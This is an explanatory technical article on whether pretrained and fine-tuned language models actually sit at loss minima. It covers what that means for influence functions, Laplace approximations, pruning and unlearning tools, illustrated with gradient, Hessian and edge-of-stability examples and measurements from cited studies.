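# Safety tools that assume a trained model sits at an optimum

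## What it means for a model to sit at an optimum

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training searches for weights that give a small loss, which is a measure of error. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell by looking at them which training data shaped a given answer or how uncertain that answer is. Researchers have therefore borrowed tools from statistics and optimisation theory. Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for more or less. Laplace approximations estimate the uncertainty in the weights, and curvature-based pruning picks out weights that a developer can delete with little increase in the loss. Some unlearning certificates bound how far a model still differs from one that was never trained on certain data. The local learning coefficient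 measures a model's complexity.

Each of these tools is derived using a step that holds only if training has reached a minimum of the loss. Modern networks typically don't reach one. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on controlling language models through their internal activity, describes their weights as "neither optimal nor stationary". How much harm this does depends on which properties of a minimum the derivation uses, and seeing that takes some calculus.

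### Loss, gradient and curvature

A loss function scores how far the network's prediction for a training example lies from the right answer. The usual training loss L(w) is the mean of those scores over all training examples, at weights w. The pruning survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions of the training loss's first and second derivatives. The gradient g lists one slope per weight, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent, the simplest training method, repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure curvature, or how each slope changes as each weight changes. The loss bends upwards sharply where curvature is high and downwards where it is negative.

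Together they predict the loss after a small change δ in the weights:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

This is the second-order Taylor expansion. The gradient term, gᵀδ, multiplies each slope by the change in its weight and adds up the results. The curvature term, ½ δᵀHδ, corrects for the curvature of the loss. The formula is exact if the loss is quadratic and otherwise accurate only close to w. Halving δ halves the gradient term and quarters the curvature term, so for small enough changes the gradient term is larger, unless the slope in that direction is zero.

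A loss with only two weights shows the parts at work. In this two-weight example,

L(a, b) = ½ (100a² + 0.01b²)

The gradient is (100a, 0.01b), and the minimum is at a = b = 0. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 100 and 0.01, so a is a steep direction and b is a flat one. The curvature along a is 10,000 times the curvature along b.

At a local minimum, the gradient must be zero, which makes the point stationary, and the curvature must not be negative in any direction. The Taylor expansion shows why. If any slope is not zero, a small step downhill lowers the loss. If all the slopes are zero but the loss curves downwards in some direction, a small step either way along that direction lowers the loss. Flipping the sign of the b term in the example leaves the origin stationary but makes it a saddle point.

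The two conditions don't guarantee a minimum when the curvature in some direction is exactly zero. For example, b³ and b⁴ both have zero slope and zero curvature at b = 0, but only b⁴ has a minimum there. Zero slope with strictly positive curvature in every direction guarantees an isolated local minimum, but large networks often don't meet this stricter condition. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that many settings of the weights can be equally good when a network has more weights than the data can determine. The Hessian can then have directions of zero curvature even at a true minimum.

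### Which loss is at its minimum

A model said to sit at an optimum could be at an optimum of at least three different losses. Two of them are the training loss, which averages over the examples the model was trained on, and the loss on the data distribution, which averages over everything the model might be given. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) sets up learning as matching a target distribution, then substitutes a finite training set because in practice one usually has only samples. The gradients of these two losses will almost never be zero at the same weights.

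The third candidate is the training loss plus a weight penalty, commonly a constant times the sum of the squared weights. At a minimum of this total, the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel, so the training loss alone still has a slope. Suppose the training loss is flat in one weight, with curvature 0.01, and is lowest when that weight is 1. If the penalty is 0.005 times the weight's square, the total is lowest at 0.5, where the slope of the training loss is −0.005. If the loss were steep instead, with curvature 100, the same penalty would move the weight only to 0.9999.

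In derivations of these tools, "optimum" often means an optimum of the penalised loss. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) includes any penalty in the loss from the start. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (Immer, 2020) does the same for Laplace approximations, where the penalty represents a prior belief about the weights. An auditor who leaves out the penalty when computing gradients and curvatures will find a nonzero gradient even on a model whose training ran to the end.

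### A small gradient far from the minimum

We train the two-weight example with gradient descent, starting at (1, 1) and taking 1,000 steps of size 0.01. The first step takes a from 1 to 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0, where it stays. Each step multiplies b by 1 − 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9999, so after 1,000 steps b has fallen only to 0.905.

Larger steps would not help much. With a step size above 0.02, a would overshoot the minimum by more each time, so the steep direction limits how fast b can move along the flat one. At a step size of 0.01, b needs about 6,900 steps to halve and about 46,000 to fall to 0.01.

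The length of the gradient, its norm, has dropped from 100 to 0.00905, about 11,000-fold, and the loss has dropped from 50.005 to 0.0041, but b has covered only a tenth of the distance to the minimum. The gradient in a flat direction is small even far from the minimum, so someone who watched only the norm would wrongly think that training had finished.

In *Unconstrained minimization*, a chapter of their textbook *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe prove that if the curvature is at least m > 0 in every direction throughout the region, the loss is at most ‖g‖²/(2m) above its minimum and the weights are at most 2‖g‖/m from the minimizer. In the example m = 0.01, which gives a distance of at most 1.81; the true distance is 0.905. Guessing m = 1 would give 0.018, which is too small by a factor of 50. They warn that m is rarely known, so they do not offer the bound as a practical stopping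 test. For a network with a completely flat direction, m is zero and the bound gives no information.

A better measure divides each slope by its curvature. Minimising the Taylor expansion over δ means solving g + Hδ = 0, and the solution is the Newton step:

δ = −H⁻¹g

If the loss is quadratic and its curvatures are positive, this step lands exactly on the minimum. The expansion also predicts how much loss the step would remove: ½ gᵀH⁻¹g. (The square root of gᵀH⁻¹g has a name of its own, the Newton decrement.) The stopped run then looks like this:

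| | Start | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (a, b) | (1, 1) | (0, 0.905) |
| Loss | 50.005 | 0.0041 |
| Gradient norm | 100 | 0.00905 |
| Newton step | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.905) |
| Predicted loss still to be gained | 50.005 | 0.0041 |

The last two rows show that further training would barely reduce the loss, even though b still has most of the distance to the minimum left to cover. A developer who cares only about performance could reasonably stop there. But the remaining distance can cause errors in a tool that divides by curvature or treats the trained weights as the location of the minimum.

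Another advantage of the predicted gain over the gradient norm is that it does not depend on the units of the weights. Expressing b in units ten times as large makes its slope ten times as large but leaves ½ gᵀH⁻¹g at 0.0041. Newton's method, which trains by repeated Newton steps, does not depend on the units either. On one family of stretched test problems, Boyd and Vandenberghe found that gradient descent became too slow to be useful once the stretching parameter passed 20, while Newton's method took nine iterations for every value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰.

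Both measures are predictions from a quadratic model of the loss, so they become less accurate as a real network's loss departs from that model. If the curvature is negative in some direction, the quadratic model has no minimum, and the Newton step can lead toward a saddle point. Both measures are also hard to compute for large networks, because the Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries.

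### What the derivations take from the assumption

The tools use the assumption in four ways, and the stopped run shows what goes wrong with each.

Pruning formulas drop the gradient term. With g = 0, the expansion reduces to L(w) + ½ δᵀHδ, so the formula predicts the effect of changing a weight from curvature alone. At the stopping point of the two-weight example, lowering b by 0.1 changes the loss by −0.00090 through the gradient term and by +0.00005 through the curvature term. Without the gradient term, the formula predicts a slight rise in the loss, but the loss actually falls.

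Influence functions and some unlearning methods invert the Hessian. The inverse converts a small tilt of the loss into the distance its minimum would shift by dividing by curvature, so the same tilt shifts the minimum 10,000 times as far along the flat direction b as along a. The inverse exists only if no curvature is zero, and the result describes the shift of a minimum only if every curvature is positive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the Hessian of a real network is usually impossible to invert or numerically unstable because some curvatures are so small.

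Influence functions also rely on the implicit function theorem, which gives conditions under which the solution of an equation moves smoothly as the equation changes. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) states the theorem for a system of equations F(ε, w) = 0, with F continuously differentiable. If a starting pair solves the system and the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to w is invertible there, then every nearby ε has a solution w(ε) on a single smooth path through the starting pair. Bae and colleagues let F be the gradient of the loss after one training example has lost a share ε of its weight. The matrix is then the Hessian, and the path traces how the minimum moves. At weights where training stopped early, F is not zero even at ε = 0, so no path of minima runs through those weights and the theorem gives no derivative there. The formula can still be evaluated, but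 the result needs another interpretation.

The remaining use is to centre a distribution on the trained weights. Immer derives the Laplace approximation by dropping the gradient, because it is zero at the optimum, and treating the remaining quadratic as a bell curve around the trained weights. If the gradient is kept, the same algebra puts the centre one Newton step away from the trained weights, which in the example is b = 0 instead of b = 0.905. Estimates of the local learning coefficient are also centred on the trained weights.

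### The Gauss-Newton matrix and damping

Practitioners rarely invert the raw Hessian. They make two changes to it, often both at once.

One is to replace it with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The weights affect the loss only through the network's outputs, and the chain rule splits the Hessian accordingly:

H = average over examples of [ JᵀCJ + Σⱼ sⱼBⱼ ]

Here J records how each output responds to each weight, and C is the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs. The slope of the loss in output j is sⱼ, and Bⱼ is the Hessian of that output with respect to the weights. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps JᵀCJ and drops the sⱼBⱼ terms. If the loss is convex in the outputs (it never bends downwards as they change), JᵀCJ has no negative curvature in any direction. Squared error and cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, are both convex in this sense. Replacing the network with its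 linear approximation at the current weights and taking the Hessian of the resulting loss gives the same matrix.

Immer gives two cases in which the substitute is exact: the network is linear in its weights, or every prediction is perfect, so that every sⱼ is zero. The two matrices generally differ even at a genuine minimum, because the gradient is an average and can be zero when individual examples have nonzero gradients that cancel out. Martens notes that several researchers found the substitute to work much better than the Hessian for training networks. Martens suggests that negative curvature is less trustworthy over long distances, but concedes that there is no completely rigorous explanation.

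The Gauss-Newton matrix can still have zero curvature in some directions, so damping adds a small constant λ to every curvature. In the two-weight example, λ = 0.01 doubles the curvature of b and halves its Newton step to 0.452. With λ = 1, the step shrinks to 0.009, while the step for the steep weight a barely changes because its curvature only goes from 100 to 101. Bae and colleagues show that damping amounts to a penalty on the squared distance from the trained weights. This penalty holds the weights in place along flat directions, so the damped and undamped calculations answer different questions, and λ determines how much the questions differ. For optimisation, Martens argues that no fixed λ can suit a whole training run, because the region where the quadratic model can be trusted keeps changing.

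With both changes the inverse exists. The gradient is exactly what it was before.

### Curvature depends on how the weights are written

The same set of networks can be written down with different numbers. Let the old weights w be a smooth, invertible function of new ones v, and let T be the matrix of derivatives of w with respect to v. Differentiating the loss once gives Tᵀg as the new gradient. Differentiating again gives

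H_new = TᵀHT + Σⱼ gⱼ · (Hessian of wⱼ with respect to v)

After a change of coordinates, the curvature has two parts. The first translates the old curvature into the new coordinates. The second comes from the bending of the coordinates and is proportional to the gradient. Martens points out that this second part vanishes if the gradient is zero or if the change of coordinates only stretches, rotates or shifts the weights.

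The gradient part can be large enough to reverse the sign of the curvature. In the two-weight example, replace b with c = b + b³, which assigns exactly one c to every b. The run stopped at b = 0.905, or c = 1.646, where the curvature is 0.01 in b but −0.00035 in c. The value in c is the sum of the translated part, 0.00084, and the gradient part, −0.00119. The network and its loss are unchanged, but the Newton step in c is now +7.4, away from the minimum at c = 0. At the minimum itself, the curvature is 0.01 in both versions. A negative curvature measured away from a stationary point may therefore result partly from how the weights are written, which complicates using the Hessian to judge where training ended.

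The Gauss-Newton matrix gains no such term. The two-weight loss is half the squared error of a model with outputs 10a and 0.1b and targets of zero, so its Gauss-Newton curvature in c is only the translated part, 0.00084. The resulting step of −3.1 points towards the minimum but overshoots it.

Some quantities still depend on the choice of coordinates at a stationary point. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, show that the Hessian H translates correctly between coordinates at a local minimum, but its determinant still changes. The determinant is a popular measure of flatness and equals the product of the Hessian's curvatures. In the two-weight example, expressing b in units ten times as large raises it from 1 to 100. They propose stating explicitly how distance between weights is measured, as a matrix G, translating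 G along with everything else, and taking the determinant of G⁻¹H.

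## Whether pretraining ends at a minimum

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model. The network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Measurements of the gradient and curvature both indicate that pretraining stops before reaching a minimum, and for many networks no minimum exists.

### Losses without a minimum

Modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size. When a normalisation layer directly follows another layer, doubling all of that layer's weights doesn't change the network's output, because the rescaling cancels the doubling. Such weights are called scale-invariant. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) prove in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* that a network with scale-invariant weights has no local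 minimum if its loss includes a penalty on the squared weights.

Shrinking the scale-invariant weights slightly doesn't change the model's outputs, so the error on the data stays the same while the penalty falls. Every setting of the weights therefore has a better one arbitrarily close by, so none is a minimum. The shrinking can always continue because the scale can be any positive number, and there is no smallest positive number.

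This loss has no stationary point either. Write w for the scale-invariant weights and g for the gradient of the data error with respect to them. Moving along w only rescales the weights, so the data error does not change and wᵀg = 0. A penalty of ρ‖w‖² adds 2ρw to the gradient, which gives wᵀ(g + 2ρw) = 2ρ‖w‖². That is positive unless w is zero, so the total gradient is never zero. Without the penalty, minima can exist, but each lies on a line of equally good settings that differ only in scale. (The arbitrary scale can also change the error bars that a Laplace approximation gives.)

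The definition used by Antorán and colleagues covers layer normalisation, the kind found in transformers, the networks behind language models. It requires only one group of weights that can be scaled together without changing the output. In a transformer, each block usually takes a normalised copy of a running total as input and adds its own output to that total. Doubling a single matrix changes the mix in the total, so it usually changes the network's output. But doubling all the weights that add to the total, including the token embeddings it starts from, doubles the total, and normalisation cancels the change. This group is therefore scale-invariant, provided that the model does not reuse its embeddings to produce the output. The invariance also breaks down at very small scales, because normalisation layers add a tiny constant before they divide.

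AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each slope by a running estimate of its typical size and separately applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. This does not minimise a loss with a penalty, so the proposition does not apply as stated, but a similar argument does. AdamW could come to rest only where its two effects cancel, at g = −ρPw, where ρ now sets the strength of the decay and P is the diagonal matrix of Adam's divisors. For nonzero scale-invariant weights, multiplying both sides by wᵀ gives zero on the left and a negative number on the right, so AdamW has no resting point with such weights.

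Without any penalty or normalisation, cross-entropy may have no minimum. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, and that probability never reaches exactly 1. Consider a model with one weight w and one training example, which assigns the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The loss is 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10, and it keeps falling as w grows. The gradient at w = 10 is also only about 0.000045 in size, so training looks finished. But the curvature is just as small, so the Newton step is +1.00005. Wherever training stops beyond w = 10, the quadratic model puts the minimum about one unit further on.

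The same thing happens with any separable data set, meaning one that a linear classifier with the right weights classifies perfectly. Adding any positive multiple of those weights to the current weights, whatever they are, lowers the loss on every example, so the gradient is never zero. Scaling up the final layer of a deep network likewise lowers the loss if the network classifies all its training examples correctly.

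Ordinary text is not fully separable, because the same words can have different continuations. The best probability for each continuation is its frequency after those words in the training text, which finite outputs can match. But if a token never follows those words, its best probability is zero, which again requires infinite outputs.

Changing the training loss can restore a minimum. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) used label smoothing, which sets the target probability slightly below 1, to ensure that a minimum existed in a small experiment. A weight penalty also works for an ordinary final layer, because the penalty on very large weights outweighs any further reduction in the original loss. In a network with normalised layers, however, a weight penalty removes the minimum for the scale-invariant weights.

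### Gradients that do not shrink

Even a loss with no minimum could become nearly flat by the end of training. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky tested this in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (2024) by tracking the gradient norm in four training tasks. To reduce sampling noise, they averaged the gradient over the whole training set for the image tasks and over batches of 100,000 for the language models.

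The gradient norm fell in two of the tasks, CIFAR-10 (a small image benchmark) and BERT (a language model with about 110 million weights) when trained with AdamW. For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, the norm hardly fell during a million training steps, although the loss kept improving. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the norm rose while the loss improved. Tran and colleagues conclude that a small gradient may be the wrong test of convergence in practice.

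They also checked whether the downhill direction pointed towards the weights where a run ended. If the loss is convex, it must point more towards them than away. For GPT-2 it pointed more away than towards with both optimisers they tried, so the slope at a given moment was a poor guide to where training was heading.

The gradient norm can rise even when a model is not moving away from a minimum. Halving scale-invariant weights doubles their gradient without changing the network's outputs. The ImageNet test used ResNet-18, whose normalisation layers make many of its weights scale-invariant, so shrinking weights could explain part of the rise there.

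Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, traced one such rise to its cause. The gradient norm more than doubled late in the training of a 120-million-weight language model on 200 billion tokens. The explanation starts from the fact that the gradient of scale-invariant weights is perpendicular to them. By Pythagoras' theorem, each gradient step therefore makes the weights longer, while weight decay makes them shorter. For plain gradient descent with random batches, the two effects balance when

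‖g‖ / ‖w‖ = √(2ρ/η)

where ρ is the weight decay and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A hundredfold cut in the learning rate raises this ratio tenfold. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so the gradient grows relative to the weights.

Defazio derives a similar balance for AdamW by a rougher argument, and notes that the theory assumes a normalisation layer directly after each weight matrix, which transformers do not have. Still, scaling the weight decay down along with the learning rate, a fix based on the prediction, removed most of the late rise in gradient norm, kept the weights' size much steadier, and lowered the loss. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports that weight decay also affects the rise in a newer method that needs no decaying learning rate. The gradient norm more than doubled with weight decay of 0.05 but was steadier with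 0.002.

These norms come from single-batch gradients, so they are less informative than the large-batch norms in the GPT-2 test. Defazio points out that noise dominates such norms when a model sees most of its text only once, so they would not approach zero even near a minimum. The late rise is therefore good evidence that the gradient norm depends on training settings, but weak evidence about how far the model is from a minimum.

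A model's behaviour can stabilise while its weights keep changing. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) examines which averages become stable when the weights may never converge. The distribution of some quantities computed from the trained model can converge, regardless of where training started. The loss curve can also be flat while the weights are still changing.

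### Stopping while the loss is still falling

Developers often stop pretraining early on purpose because their compute is limited. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can add 1% more weights by using about 1% fewer tokens. A run is compute-optimal if it splits its compute between weights and tokens in the way that gives the lowest loss. At that split, a small trade between the two leaves the loss almost unchanged, so 1% more tokens must lower the loss by about as much as 1% more weights would. Larger models still have lower losses, so training on more tokens would lower the loss too. By this argument, a compute-optimal run always stops before the loss has levelled off.

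Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI drew this conclusion in 2020 and recommended training very large models and stopping well before convergence. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the estimate of the best split to roughly 20 tokens per weight. Many developers now train on far more tokens per weight because a smaller model costs less to run. OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, trained on 4 trillion tokens, or about 570 per weight. The 120-million-weight model with the growing gradient trained on nearly 1,700 per weight.

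Longer training brings a model closer to a minimum, if there is one, but progress along flat directions is slow. In the two-weight example, b is 0.905 after 1,000 steps and 0.368 after 10,000. The loss falls from 0.0041 to 0.0007 between those points, but b still has more than a third of its original distance left to cover.

Lowering the learning rate near the end has a different effect. Suppose that random batches add an error of +1 or −1 to the slope of a at every step. With steps of 0.01, a then jumps between +0.01 and −0.01 and never settles, and this adds 0.005 to the loss. Now cut the step size to 0.001 for 100 further steps:

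| | Before the cut | 100 steps after |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance of a from its minimum | 0.01 | 0.0023 |
| Distance of b from its minimum | 0.905 | 0.904 |
| Average loss | 0.0091 | 0.0043 |

The loss has more than halved, almost entirely because a is closer to zero. But b has barely moved, and smaller steps make it move ten times more slowly. The loss therefore drops sharply and then plateaus, which someone could mistake for reaching a minimum. If the learning rate falls to zero, the weights stop moving even if the gradient isn't zero.

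The reverse also happens in real models. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, changed the learning rate partway through training language models of 22 million and 130 million weights. Doubling the rate raised the loss at first, but after the usual learning-rate decay at the end of the run, the models with the higher rate had the lower loss. The two-weight picture predicts this result if larger steps cover more ground in flat directions but add more noise in steep ones.

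Pretraining need not end at convergence, as the schedule for OLMo-2 7B shows. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) report in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that its learning rate followed a cosine curve designed to reach a tenth of the peak at 5 trillion tokens. The developers stopped the run at 4 trillion, where the curve gives a rate of about 19% of the peak. They then lowered the rate to zero over another 50 billion tokens, but used a different mix of text, with only about half from the original collection, so the model was training on a different loss when the rate reached zero.

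### The edge of stability

If the learning rate η is high enough, training cannot settle even in steep directions. Along a direction with curvature h, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training can settle only if the curvature is below 2/η. In the two-weight example that limit is 200, twice the curvature of the steep weight a.

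The curvature of a neural network's loss changes during training, unlike that of a quadratic loss. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when they trained networks by gradient descent on the full data set, the largest curvature typically rose until it was close to 2/η, then hovered there. In this regime, which they named the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls over longer periods. On a quadratic loss, training would diverge as soon as the curvature passed 2/η. In a real network, the growing oscillations push the weights towards regions of lower curvature, which keeps training from diverging.

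A model at this edge keeps bouncing across the steep directions instead of settling. Tran and colleagues found signs of this in almost all their networks. At the end of a typical step, the loss was already rising in the direction of that step, which suggests the step had gone too far. GPT-2 was the exception when trained on text in its original order, but it showed the same pattern when they shuffled the text.

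For Adam, the relevant curvature is that of the Hessian after rescaling by Adam's divisors. Kalra and colleagues derive its limit as

(2/η − ρ) × (1 + β)/(1 − β)

where β controls momentum, the averaging of the current gradient with earlier ones. With the common value β = 0.9, the second factor is 19. In their own training runs with AdamW, the largest rescaled curvature stayed near the limit while the learning rate was constant, then rose again when the rate fell and the limit moved up. Lowering the learning rate therefore reduces the noise but also lets the weights enter more sharply curved regions.

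### Negative curvature during pretraining

The edge of stability concerns large positive curvatures. Researchers have also found negative curvatures in trained networks for years, and a local minimum cannot have any. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) reports them in an image classifier with 28 million weights. The researchers trained it for hundreds of epochs (passes through the data), chose the learning rate from 100 candidates, and cut it twice during training. Poor or brief training is therefore unlikely to explain the negative curvatures.

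*How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* found that the negative curvatures grew in proportion to the training loss in a network with 6,220 weights, trained on 500 images. This is probably because negative curvature can come only from the part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out, and that part shrinks as predictions improve. Language models never predict text perfectly, so that part does not vanish for them.

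For scale-invariant weights w, the loss has negative curvature in some direction wherever the gradient g is not zero. Scaling the weights by k divides their gradient by k, and differentiating that relation at k = 1 gives Hw = −g, where H is the Hessian. Rescaling w does not change the loss, so wᵀg = 0 and wᵀHw = 0. If H had no negative curvature, wᵀHw = 0 would imply Hw = 0, which contradicts the nonzero gradient. This part of the negative curvature comes from the redundant scale of the weights, so it does not show that moving in that direction could improve the model.

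*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of measurements on language models. It covers over 3,000 checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from more than 100 pretraining runs. The models had 43, 104, 344 or 787 million weights, and most runs used the smallest size. By default, the runs used AdamW and web text. The learning rate rose during the first 4% of steps, stayed constant, then decayed over the last 20%.

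Measuring the lowest curvature is difficult because its direction varies so much between batches. Suppose the full loss is the average of two batches, one with curvatures of 3 and −1 in two directions and the other with −1 and 3 in the same directions. The lowest curvature in each batch is −1, but the average is +1 in both directions, so the full loss has no negative curvature. Cai and colleagues found something similar when they compared ten real batches at one checkpoint. The directions of lowest curvature were nearly perpendicular to one another, while the directions of highest curvature largely agreed. An estimate from a single batch can therefore make the loss look much more like a saddle than it is.

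They solve this by drawing a fresh batch at every step. They start with a vector and repeatedly subtract a small multiple of its product with the curvature matrix. If the average curvature in some direction is negative, the vector's component along that direction grows exponentially. They then add a constant to all the curvatures and search for the smallest constant that stops the growth. The negative of that constant is their estimate of the lowest curvature.

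They used this method and found negative curvature throughout pretraining, at every model size. After the initial rise in the learning rate, the negative curvature was mostly less than a tenth the magnitude of the largest positive curvature. They call this state the edge of convexity because the loss is nearly convex by this measure, but never fully convex.

The search always ends on a positive constant, so even a model without negative curvature would receive a small negative estimate. This weakens the evidence slightly, but a separate test supports the finding. Cai and colleagues replaced the loss around a checkpoint with its quadratic approximation and continued training on that. This training diverged at every learning rate they tried, although training on the real loss was stable. Negative curvature explains the divergence, because a quadratic loss that curves downwards in any direction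 has no minimum. When they added the estimated constant to the curvatures, training on the approximation became stable at lower learning rates.

The ratio of one tenth applies to the Hessian after rescaling by Adam's divisors and adding the weight decay, measured on text that none of the models had trained on. The ordinary Hessian also has negative curvature, because the rescaling doesn't change the number of negative directions and the weight decay can only reduce that number. But the ratio does not carry over to the ordinary Hessian, and the tools mostly use either that or the Gauss-Newton matrix.

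A tenth of the largest curvature can also be much larger than the curvature of the flat directions. In the two-weight example, the largest curvature is 100. If a third weight had a curvature of −10, the model would just meet the standard of one tenth, but that curvature would be 1,000 times the size of b's, which is 0.01. Damping would have to exceed 10 to make every curvature positive. That much damping would shrink b's Newton step from 0.905 to less than 0.001 and remove nearly all the information about the flat direction.

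### When the edge of stability disappears

Cai and colleagues used the same quadratic approximation, with the constant added, to test for the edge of stability. They trained on it for 25 or 50 steps at various learning rates to find the lowest rate at which training diverged. At many checkpoints, that rate was close to the one used in the real training run. In one example, training on the approximation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real run's rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

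Unlike negative curvature, the edge of stability was not universal. It depended on three settings:

- **Batch size.** Runs with 512 or 1,024 sequences per batch spent more of their training at the edge than runs with 256. Below a threshold that varied with the data set, the approximation stayed stable at every learning rate tested once the early phase was over.
- **Peak learning rate.** At a peak of 0.04, far above the best value, the highest stable rate was only about a tenth of the rate in use. These runs were well past the edge, and they ended with a higher loss.
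- **Learning-rate decay.** When the rate fell, training often moved into the stable range. After a moderate cut, the curvature could grow until training was back at the edge. After a large enough cut, it did not return during the rest of the run.

The last result matters most for finished models, because developers normally lower the learning rate before release. A finished model may well have stopped oscillating along the steepest directions of the loss. That would remove one objection to treating it as being at a minimum, but the negative curvature would remain.

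### Larger models and the Muon optimiser

Other measurements from 2026 cover larger models but show less about each. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimated the distribution of curvatures in models including OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. They nudged the weights slightly in opposite directions and compared the two gradients, which avoided computing second derivatives. For the OpenAI model, they report "extremely large negative eigenvalues", meaning strongly negative curvatures.

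They rightly describe this result as "only indicative". They used passages of only 64 tokens from a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and approximated the curvatures with ten steps of an iterative method. The work on smaller models showed that a limited sample exaggerates negative curvature. The result gives no reason to think that very large models are closer to a minimum, but it can't establish how negative their curvature is on the full training data.

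Kalra and colleagues used a measurement that takes much less compute. They found the critical step size, which is how large a step in the direction of a training update has to be before the loss rises. This takes about five or six evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives. Dividing 2 by the critical step size gives a measure of curvature. In OLMo-2 7B, this measure fell early in training, then kept rising through the rest of the 4 trillion tokens and the additional 50 billion, so the loss surface around the model was still changing when training ended.

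This measure is roughly an average of the curvatures, weighted by how strongly the gradient points in each direction. It is therefore barely affected by curvature in directions where the gradient has only a small component, even if that curvature is negative. When the two-weight run stops, for example, the gradient points entirely along b, so the measure would be 0.01 and would not reflect the curvature of 100 along a.

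All these results concern Adam or simpler optimisers, but developers increasingly use Muon. Muon replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix that has the same directions but equal strength in all of them, so the size of a step depends on the learning rate and not on the size of the gradient. Without momentum, Muon would keep taking full-sized steps even very close to a minimum, so it could settle only if the learning rate fell.

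Chen and colleagues studied Muon mainly without momentum, on models of 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion weights. In the 130-million-weight runs, a version of the largest curvature suited to Muon's steps approached the stability limit of 2/η while the learning rate η was constant. In the billion-weight runs, the average change in loss from a single step stayed close to zero, but the loss still fell over longer periods, so the runs had not converged. They tested momentum, which practitioners normally use, only on the 130-million-weight model. Successive steps then pointed in similar directions instead of partly reversing, but the average change in loss per step was still near zero.

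### What remains unmeasured

No single model has all of these measurements, and the most informative ones come from the smaller models:

| Measurement | Largest language model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm over a very large batch | 124 million weights | Tran and colleagues |
| Largest curvature under Muon | 130 million | Chen and colleagues |
| Lowest curvature, averaged over many batches | 787 million | Cai and colleagues |
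| Average loss change per Muon step | 1 billion | Chen and colleagues |
| Curvature along the training step | 7 billion | Kalra and colleagues |
| Distribution of curvatures on a small sample | about 120 billion | Granziol and Juarev |

The size of the remaining gradient and the amount of negative curvature on the training data are not publicly known for the most capable current models. Extrapolating from measurements at 787 million weights is risky because larger models also differ in batch size, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, and these settings changed the results even among small models.

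The measurements also don't show how far the weights are from a minimum along flat directions, which is what matters most for tools that divide by curvature. The Newton step would estimate this distance only if the curvatures were positive and the quadratic approximation held all the way to the minimum. The experiments on small models cast doubt on both conditions. Outsiders could make some progress with open-weight models, but they would need a sample of the original training text. To repeat the measurements on AdamW runs, they would also need Adam's running estimates from the end of training, which developers often don't release with the weights.

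## Where fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and early stopping leave a model

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers, then train it with reinforcement learning, and sometimes average several versions of the weights. Each stage optimises something different, so even a model at a minimum of its pretraining loss would not stay there. Before applying a tool that assumes an optimum, an auditor has to ask which loss, if any, the released weights could minimise.

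### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning continues training on prompts paired with good responses. It normally keeps the cross-entropy loss but averages it over the new data, often counting only the response tokens. The resulting weights can at best minimise this fine-tuning loss.

The two-weight example shows what happens to the pretraining loss. Start from the run that stopped at (0, 0.905), and suppose that the fine-tuning loss has the same curvatures but its minimum at (0.1, 2):

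F(a, b) = ½ (100(a − 0.1)² + 0.01(b − 2)²)

After 100 steps of size 0.01, the weights are (0.1, 0.916). The steep weight a reached its new target in one step, while b has barely moved. The pretraining loss has risen from 0.0041 to 0.504, and the norm of its gradient from 0.009 to 10. A short run can therefore take a model far from a stationary point of its pretraining loss even if the weights hardly change in most directions.

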